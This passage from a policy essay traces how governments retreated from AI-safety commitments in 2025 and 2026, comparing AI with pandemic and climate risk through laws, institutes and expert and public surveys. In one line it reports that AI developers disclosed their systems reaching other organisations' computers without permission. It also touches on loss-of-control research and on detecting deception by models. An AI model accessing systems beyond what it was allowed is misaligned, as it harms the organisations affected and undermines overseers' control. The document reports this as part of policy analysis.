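On the day of the closing speeches, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. France had questioned the directive before Trump's election, according to Kraus, so American pressure cannot be the only reason. Three days after the Commission's announcement, Britain renamed its institute.

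At the start of June 2025, the United States renamed its AI safety institute. That same month, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that does not contain the word "safety". The main dangers they named were strain on electricity grids and the possibility that some people or firms would miss out on the technology. A year earlier, ministers had paired most promises about AI with a list of risks.

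In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules had been due in August 2026 and would now start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Large European companies had also asked for a delay, and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause. The Parliament and national governments were still working on the proposal in March 2026.

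The delay is weak evidence that attention to catastrophic risk has faded, though it is often listed as part of the retreat from AI safety. It covers uses such as hiring, where a biased system can do serious harm without threatening large numbers of lives. The Commission did not change the starting date of the duties for the most capable models.

In February 2026, India held the next summit in New Delhi and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its main concerns were skills, access to computing power and economic development, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. More than eighty governments endorsed the voluntary final declaration, including those of the United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the one in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. In a little over two years, the summits had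 grown from a small meeting to a very large one, and their focus had moved from the most dangerous models to a wide range of other subjects.

### What changed at the two institutes

The British institute did more after it was renamed than before. The government had given its predecessor, a task force set up in 2023, an initial £100 million, and by 2025 the institute was receiving about £66 million a year. Its technical staff grew from around 30 in spring 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, though some of that growth came before the renaming. It tested 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by December 2025, so it kept testing at about the same pace. The number of models tested is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were.

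When the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on the criminal use of AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That subject is closer to the warnings of 2023 than bias is, so the renaming was not a retreat from work on catastrophic risk.

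Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024 and about the same for its successor in 2026, a small fraction of the British budget. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. When the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the centre, which tests products for danger, also became responsible for helping to sell them abroad by resisting foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome.

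The centre nevertheless continued testing, and worked with its British counterpart to look for weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and much less secure than American ones. The evaluation was real technical work, but the administration would also have welcomed its result. An equally critical public report on an American model would be better evidence of the centre's independence.

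The two governments had also helped form an international network of such institutes in late 2024. Its members renamed it in December 2025, dropping "safety" from that name too.

### Competing explanations

Kraus gives most weight to American politics but says it can't explain everything. Some Republicans, he writes, regard "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit group of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". Such critics could cite the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code, which both listed bias and disinformation alongside weapons and loss of control. The administration also objected to European fines on American technology companies and threatened tariffs over foreign rules it considered discriminatory.

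Kraus's second cause is rivalry with China. Before Trump returned to office, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach superhuman AI first. In January 2025 the release of DeepSeek's R1 model caused record losses in the shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Kraus also describes pressure from companies and benefits from AI that politicians could see. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Ukraine said that drones partly guided by AI, costing less than $250,000 in total, had done $7 billion of damage to Russian aircraft.

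The four causes together could fit almost any sequence of events, but the dates help to separate them. Industry pressure and fear of falling behind were influencing policy in France by late 2023, long before the American election. The change of American government explains the revoked order and the tone of the American renaming. It may also explain some delay in Britain, where the Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but kept postponing the bill. British ministers reportedly wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington.

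Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, puts more of the blame on the people who wanted regulation. He wrote in December 2024, when Biden's order was still in force but clearly in danger. He argues that ChatGPT opened a policy window before AI could do much large-scale harm, so advocates tried to regulate models that did not yet exist. Their proposals would have imposed immediate costs on companies without noticeably improving anyone's life. Advocates hedged their claims about AI and biological weapons, but some policymakers still became more alarmed than the evidence justified. When early tests found limited danger, those who had stressed the subject lost credibility.

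According to Leicht, alliances made matters worse. To save the rules for general-purpose models, European advocates had to help save the whole AI Act, which conservatives and industry disliked for other reasons. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, so opponents could present its support as an attempt to protect jobs. Wiener made substantial concessions, but most critics still opposed the bill. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and had rehearsed their arguments.

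He was right that the opposition would last. In August 2025 investors and technology executives announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. But premature regulation may not have created this opposition, because companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have organised against binding rules whenever a legislature proposed them.

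Britain is a rough test of the two accounts. The government never published an AI safety bill, so opponents had little to organise against. If Leicht's explanation were sufficient, ministers should have had no reason to back away from the legislation they had promised. Similarly, the G7 code placed almost no burden on companies, yet the leaders still dropped its subject in 2025. Kraus's account fits both cases better. Leicht's fits California better, where the fight over one bill produced a lasting coalition.

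Neither of them thinks that politicians simply forgot. Forgetting is hard to detect here anyway, because most of the steps were deliberate and publicly explained. The British bill comes closest to a case of fading attention, because the law did not appear even though no minister repealed or renounced anything.

### The view that the fears were overstated

Some politicians and business groups thought governments had been too frightened of AI from the start. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He said the response at conferences about a new technology is often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift"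 away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a factual claim, whereas Vance and Richards had argued about priorities. Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to the prediction that one company's model would start improving itself, pull far ahead of the rest and become uncontrollable. He argued that several companies were instead releasing models of similar quality and overtaking one another every few months.

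This was a fair description of mid-2025, and it was evidence against predictions of a runaway leader by then. It was much weaker evidence against predictions that the danger would come from later models. Close competition also does not make each model safer, since a company with rivals a few months behind has less time for testing.

Evidence of biological risk from AI grew while political attention faded. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice in the month of his veto, and they reported in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that evidence of AI risks involving weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. It cited a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI expected its models to cross its own high-risk threshold for biology soon, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a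 new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Much of this evidence came from the developers, who might gain from making their products sound powerful but also had to pay for the safeguards.

The sceptics may therefore have been right about 2023 but wrong about the trend that followed. Their argument does not show that evidence had led governments to revise their judgement of the risk. Newsom, who vetoed the most important safety bill of the period, said he took the threat seriously.

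### New laws during the retreat

On 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

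SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it creates no new liability for harm the models cause. It follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who had recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting without endorsing any particular bill. Like SB 1047, it uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers. Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 had been that approach, so his objection to it can't have been decisive. The burden on companies probably mattered more, and Anthropic supported the new bill.

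New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will still require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Both states acted despite pressure from Washington. House Republicans had included a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in the 2025 tax bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

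The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. A code of practice published in July explained how developers could comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so compliance in the first year depended more on their willingness than on enforcement.

That August, Kraus listed other work that had continued, including 18 new AI laws in California and an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes, but he thought such efforts were becoming the exception. SB 53 and the RAISE Act came later, and with them American developers faced more binding duties on catastrophic risk at the start of 2026 than they had under Biden's order.

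### Whether institutions outlast regulation

Leicht thought advocates should have used the first policy window to build and protect AI safety institutes instead of pushing for binding rules. He argued that institutes attract less opposition at the start and can build expertise and credibility for when the danger is easier to see. Fifteen months later, the record was mixed.

| Measure | Bound companies? | Condition in March 2026 |
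|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Never withdrawn, but later summits turned to other subjects |
| G7 code of conduct | No | Still in use; some developers publish reports on how they follow it |
| American executive order | Yes, to report | Revoked in January 2025 |
| British institute | No | Renamed, with more staff and steady testing |
| American institute | No | Renamed, still testing, with a new role in trade policy |
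| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | In force since August 2025, with fines to follow |
| SB 1047 | It would have | Vetoed, then replaced by the weaker SB 53 |

Both institutes survived, the American one under a hostile administration. Leicht had warned that the American institute's power and reach were in danger along with Biden's order. No law protected the institute, because bills to establish it in statute had failed in 2024. But large AI developers had joined other organisations in urging Congress to make it permanent, since they preferred one competent federal tester to many state regulators. Patashnik's theory predicts that an office with such allies would last.

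But the EU's binding rules also survived, despite resistance from three of the bloc's largest members. How governments adopted the two measures seems to explain why the AI Act survived and the executive order did not. A new president could cancel the order in a day, but no single election can remove the AI Act, which has the same protection as Europe's emissions trading system. When the Commission did propose changes to the Act, they were to the part covering hiring and loans.

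The institutes may also have survived because they had no power to stop anyone. Even in 2026, a developer could legally refuse to let either of them test a model before release. Leicht would answer that the institutes had to accept this limit to last until the next window, when governments will need people who know how to test a model. That trade-off is sensible if serious harm gives some warning first. He concedes that his case is weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because an institute with excellent staff but no authority could then do little more than describe the problem.

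## Whether expert belief and public concern stayed the same

Policy on pandemics, climate change and AI weakened in 2025, and the panic-and-neglect account assumes that experts were as worried as before. They mostly were, though climate scientists changed their minds in opposite directions. The public's stated concern changed less than governments' behaviour did. But when people ranked the country's problems, COVID-19 almost disappeared from the list, and AI had never been near the top.

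### AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the main question, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The fourth row below gives the year by which the researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

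| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Even odds that machines do every task better | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even odds that every occupation can be automated | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The researchers' estimate rose a little, although the median doubled. Few people need to have changed their minds to double the median, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers and the group was already split almost evenly between those who said 5% or less and those who said 10% or more. If 49 of 100 people say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and two more joining them would raise it to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in the latest round, according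 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press.

The estimated dates moved more. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, researchers made their dates about twelve years earlier, while their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. The political alarm of 2023 came during this shift. By December 2024, with a hostile administration about to take office in Washington, the dates had moved another five years earlier.

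The response rate fell with each survey, which could bias the results if worried researchers are more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the end. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. But these checks are for 2023, and the 2024 response rate was a third lower. The 2022 figure is also weak, because AI Impacts gives different versions of the question to different people and only about 150 answered this version.

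Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey's wording promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. Wording certainly affects the answers. In the latest round, the predicted dates for machines doing "every task" and "every occupation" were 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. But the same wording should bias every round by about the same amount, so the objection casts more doubt on the level of the estimates than on the trend.

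AI Impacts asked its questions before most of the political retreat, which is a bigger limitation for the claim about fading attention. The Paris summit and the renaming of the two safety institutes came in 2025. The best substitute for that year is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and one bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Its results show that experts were still worried, but not whether they were more worried than in 2023, because there is no earlier edition to compare them with.

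Surveys from 2026 are small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same survey. In the larger AI Impacts survey of 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace. The Cybernews and AI Impacts surveys asked different questions, and the margin of error with 103 people is about ten points, so this is only weak evidence that opinion has moved.

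Individual researchers have made much stronger statements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is far more alarming than a 10% answer to the AI Impacts question quoted above, which has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about even. The organisation that recorded the interviews acknowledges that its sample is not representative. The AI Impacts sample, by contrast, underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who receive fewer invitations because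 they publish less than they used to.

### Where AI experts never agreed

Average survey answers hide a great deal of disagreement among experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, 34% wanted AI to develop faster than it was, and another 34% wanted it to develop more slowly.

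Researchers agree more about prioritizing safety. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give safety more priority, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in a later survey that defined safety more broadly. By 2024, the figure in the AI Impacts series was 72%.

Experts can also believe in a danger without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That doesn't contradict the 10% median, because the open question measured salience rather than belief.

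In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get the two sides to agree by paying 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to argue for several months. The arguments hardly changed either group's views. The median AI expert ended with a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters ended at about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The experts expected a system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. That makes the superforecasters' low risk estimates somewhat less reassuring, though they could have misjudged the speed of progress and still be right about the danger.

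The institute's newer panel, which answers questions at regular intervals, is just as divided about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question about whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

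Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned their own assessment, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), said its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The full report of January 2025 found broad agreement that existing systems could not escape human control, but some experts thought it implausible that later systems would, while others thought it likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described more evidence of dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology, but still found no consensus on loss of control. In both 2023 and 2025, a politician could have found a credentialed expert who was not worried, so expert disagreement can't explain why governments acted in the first year and retreated in the second.

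### Pandemic probabilities

No survey series like that of AI Impacts seems to exist for pandemic specialists, but several groups have published yearly probabilities. In 2021 the Center for Global Development reported estimates that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 had a 2.5% to 3.3% chance of occurring each year. The estimates came from Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemic risk for insurers and governments. Modellers doing this kind of work simulate outbreaks based on how often viruses jump from animals to people in different places. They give each outbreak a contagiousness and a death rate, then simulate its spread along real travel routes. The yearly probability is the share of many thousands of simulated years in which deaths reach a chosen level.

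Marani and colleagues reached a similar figure in the same year using historical records instead of simulated viruses. They fitted a curve to how often epidemics of each intensity had occurred since 1600, and estimated the chance of one like COVID-19 at about 2% a year. Historical records undercount small outbreaks, and medicine has changed since 1600, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

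A yearly risk of 2.5% sounds small. The chance of escaping for one year is 0.975, and the chance of escaping for 25 years in a row is 0.975 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.53. So the chance of at least one such pandemic is

1 − 0.975²⁵ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

If the risk of a pandemic is 2.5% a year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 47%. At 2% a year the chance is 40%, and at 3.3% it is 57%. This is true if the risk is the same every year and a pandemic in one year doesn't change the risk in the next. Over a four-year term of office, a 2.5% annual risk gives a chance of less than 10%. A president who neglects preparedness will therefore probably not face a pandemic during that term, but a country that neglects it for a generation has roughly even odds of facing one.

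There is little sign that specialists lowered their estimates as COVID-19 receded. In 2017, a group led by Metabiota's Nita Madhav put the annual chance of an influenza pandemic killing about 6 million people or more at 1%. A later estimate is higher, partly because it isn't limited to influenza, so comparing the two doesn't show that specialists raised their estimates either. Von Agris and colleagues dispute that outbreaks are becoming more common, but they had made similar criticisms from outside the agencies, which did not adopt them.

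AI may be the main reason estimates change. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Over 25 years those figures come to about 7% and 31%. Most of the specialists didn't expect AI to reach that standard until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already reached it when the institute's partners ran the test.

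The current risk is still uncertain, because answering written questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work, and the specialists were judging a hypothetical. They also thought that safeguards on the models and checks on who orders synthetic DNA would bring the risk back to about 0.4%. Still, by their reasoning, the case for preparedness had become stronger in the same year that the United States made its largest cuts to preparedness.

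### What climate scientists revised

Climate science has the longest record of repeated assessments. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged it at least 90% likely that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming. It raised that figure to 95% in 2013 and called human influence "unequivocal" in 2021. Agreement also rose in surveys of scientists. In a 2009 paper, Doran and Zimmerman reported that 82% of the American and Canadian earth scientists they surveyed considered human activity a significant cause of warming. Myers and colleagues repeated the question in 2021 with a more international group, and 91% agreed. In both surveys, agreement was higher among those who study the climate.

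A claim about catastrophe depends more on how severe warming will be than on what causes it. One measure of severity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 and 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C, so both the lowest and the highest values became less plausible. The panel also concluded that many kinds of damage would be worse at a given temperature than it had thought in its previous round of reports.

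However, scientists now expect less warming than they did in 2015. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement that year, Climate Action Tracker estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Ten years later, its estimate was about 2.6°C. Much of the difference comes from cheaper clean energy and new laws, including policies that some governments are now repealing. Politicians can reasonably be less alarmed than in 2015, but the lower estimate doesn't justify undoing those policies. Many scientists are still more pessimistic than the model projections. When the Guardian surveyed IPCC authors in 2024, 77% of the 380 who replied expected at least 2.5°C.

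### What the public says when asked

People's stated concern is easy to misread because small changes in a question can change the answer enormously. Three polls of Americans in the second half of 2025, or shortly before, found anything from 43% to 85% worried about AI, depending on the question:

| Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 43% |
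| Yahoo and YouGov | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | Likely that AI will escape human control | 63% |
| Verasight | Concerned about losing human oversight of AI | 85% |

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the figures from the Yahoo poll. Many respondents were probably giving a general opinion of AI rather than a considered forecast, since the figures taken literally mean that some people think AI is likely to destroy humanity but aren't concerned about it. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* has the highest figure partly because respondents could choose from three degrees of concern but only one answer for no concern.

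Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2025) has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% at the end of 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. It was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Concern rose during the alarm over AI in 2023 and then stayed about the same, while governments began to talk more about AI's opportunities and less about its dangers. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI kept rising over the same years, from 26% in late 2022 to 47%.

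Pew's question covers jobs and privacy as much as catastrophe. YouGov asks specifically about AI causing the end of the human race, and its results have changed more. The share of people who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% a few months later. These figures are the best evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe faded a little after 2023, though it had largely returned by the middle of 2025, a year before the incidents that brought the subject back into politics.

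Attitudes differed between countries. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. By contrast, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, based on a repeated survey in 17 countries, found that more people were worried and fewer saw a net benefit. Politicians in Berlin or Paris could have claimed public support for a more relaxed approach only by citing the Stanford figures and ignoring the Melbourne ones. In the United States, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had been recovering, but Gallup (2026) found that it had fallen from 31% to 27%.

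Concern about climate change has been much steadier. From 2019 to 2025, Gallup found that between 39% and 46% of Americans worried "a great deal" about it, with a slight decline after 2020. Concern about infectious disease fell. In March 2020, Pew found that 79% of Americans considered its spread a major threat to the country, and by the spring of 2022 fewer than 60% did. Pew's switch from telephone to online interviews may account for some of the fall, and less concern was reasonable once most people had been vaccinated. Pew's question measures fear of disease in general, so it may be a poor guide to how likely people thought another pandemic was.

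### How high the public ranks each danger

COVID-19 is the clearest case of collapsing salience. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's most important problem, and by 2023 hardly anyone did. Part of that drop reflects the flaw Wlezien identified, that people stop naming a problem when conditions improve. Pew's yearly priorities survey shows nearly the same fall, even though Pew asks about each subject separately, so that a new worry doesn't automatically push out an old one. The share who said that dealing with the coronavirus should be a top priority for the president and Congress fell from 78% in January 2021 to 60% a year later and 26% in January 2023. Neither question mentions preparing for the next pandemic. Pollsters seldom asked about that, which is a sign of how little attention it got.

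In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of Europeans who called climate change a very serious problem was 79% in 2019 and 77% in 2023. The share who called it the single most serious problem facing the world fell from 23% to 17%. Concern changed little over those four years while priority fell, which is the pattern that studies of the "finite pool of worry" found during the pandemic. In the United States, the share who wanted climate change to be a top priority rose briefly from 38% in 2021, then fell to 36% by 2024.

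AI ranked low among public concerns from the start. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement on the subject, but the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Voters had never been interested in AI catastrophe, so the attention that faded between 2023 and 2025 was that of politicians and their advisers. It may have faded so quickly because ministers who dropped the subject didn't have to answer to voters for it.

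### A claimed collapse in concern about AI

In 2026, however, campaigners circulated a statistic that public concern about losing control of AI had nearly halved in two years, from 67% to 36%. They attributed it to the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public communication about AI. If true, it would be the best evidence of the public forgetting a catastrophic risk.

The evidence doesn't support the claimed fall from 67% to 36% over two years. The Seismic survey was conducted once, in June 2025, so it can't measure a change over time. The 67% presumably comes from another organisation's poll, with different wording and a different sample, and the table of American polls above shows how large a gap those differences alone can create. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%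 in various polls, including Seismic's. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to move the public, so a fall from 67% to 36% would have been their strongest evidence, but they don't mention one. When the foundation announced the survey, it said that concern about AI was on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream.

Their own argument is about what moves people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last. The method only compares messages with each other, so those ranked last might still persuade some people.

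Hoes and Gilardi tested how such messages affect people's opinions in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in every group. This counts against critics' long-standing complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems like bias and misinformation.

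The result may explain the dip in YouGov's figures. If reading a few warnings raises concern, a year in which leaders stopped issuing them could lower it. But the experiments measured opinions right after people read the headlines, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would change anyone's vote.

Taken from each alarm to the latest comparable figures, most of which end in 2025 or earlier, the three dangers compare as follows.

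| Risk | Expert belief | Stated public concern | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Held at around 2 to 3% a year for one like COVID-19; higher if AI makes pathogens easier to create | Fell from its 2020 peak | Fell steeply |
| Climate change | Rose for the damage at a given temperature; fell for how much warming to expect | Held, with a slight decline | Fell modestly |
| AI | Rose slightly on the size of the risk and clearly on how soon; always divided | Rose until 2023, then roughly held, with a dip in fear of extinction | Low throughout among voters; fell among politicians |

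## What new outbreaks and AI incidents changed in 2026

If governments retreated because people had stopped thinking about a danger, a reminder of it should bring back some of the policy. Two of the three dangers produced such reminders in 2026. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had its largest Ebola epidemic, and AI developers disclosed that their systems had reached other organisations' computers without permission.

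If policies returned quickly after the new events, that would support the idea that fading attention had caused the retreat. If they didn't return, the result would be harder to interpret, because attention might never have been the obstacle, or the events might have attracted too little of it. Those explanations are hard to tell apart without polls that asked the same question before and after the events.

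### Two predictions

In early 2021, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as a practice run. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) thought the practice run had failed and made a pessimistic prediction based on COVID-19.

His main example was gain-of-function research on viruses, in which an accident could start a pandemic. Governments pay for much of it, and Soares thought only about half a dozen researchers really wanted it to continue. A ban should therefore have been easy after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, but governments had not imposed one. AI would be much harder, because enormous commercial interests favour continuing and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that an AI warning shot would not make governments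 act sensibly either. Advisers who understood the danger might become more senior in time, but he doubted they would have much influence.

Some readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that governments had worked to fix the millennium computer bug, secure Soviet nuclear weapons and track asteroids, sometimes before anything went wrong. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of those problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. Another reader suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to slow down even if policy didn't change.

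In late 2023 Matthew Barnett predicted that society would take AI risk seriously, since Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and hearings in Congress had all come while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved, and was more worried that governments would rush to write bad ones. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Trump revoked the executive order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, but the 2035 deadline is still years away.

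It can also be unclear whether an event was a warning shot. A commenter on another sceptical essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because the worst did not happen, anyone who isn't already worried can treat the event as a minor fault that engineers will fix.

### The ban on risky virus research

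Soares's main example became weaker on 28 July 2026, when the US government published the rules on gain-of-function research that Trump had ordered in May 2025. The rules came almost nine months after the last deadline for them. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called them the first explicit prohibition on such research.

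The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project might fall into one of these categories, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Each year, the board can also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work falls outside these categories. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

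Supporters of tighter controls disagreed about the new US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who had criticised such experiments for years, welcomed most of it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought it could turn out too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

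Lipsitch has a point, because the ban depends on a judgement about whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". According to a footnote, scientists should also weigh these consequences against possible medical benefits, and two reviewers could easily reach different answers. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, argues that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

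The policy is much narrower than the worldwide ban Soares had in mind. It covers only research with federal funding, and officials concede in a footnote that stopping the rest would require legislation. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government list, even though scientists can use computers to design new viruses. The policy's effect depends largely on guidance that each funding agency still has to write. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance was due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

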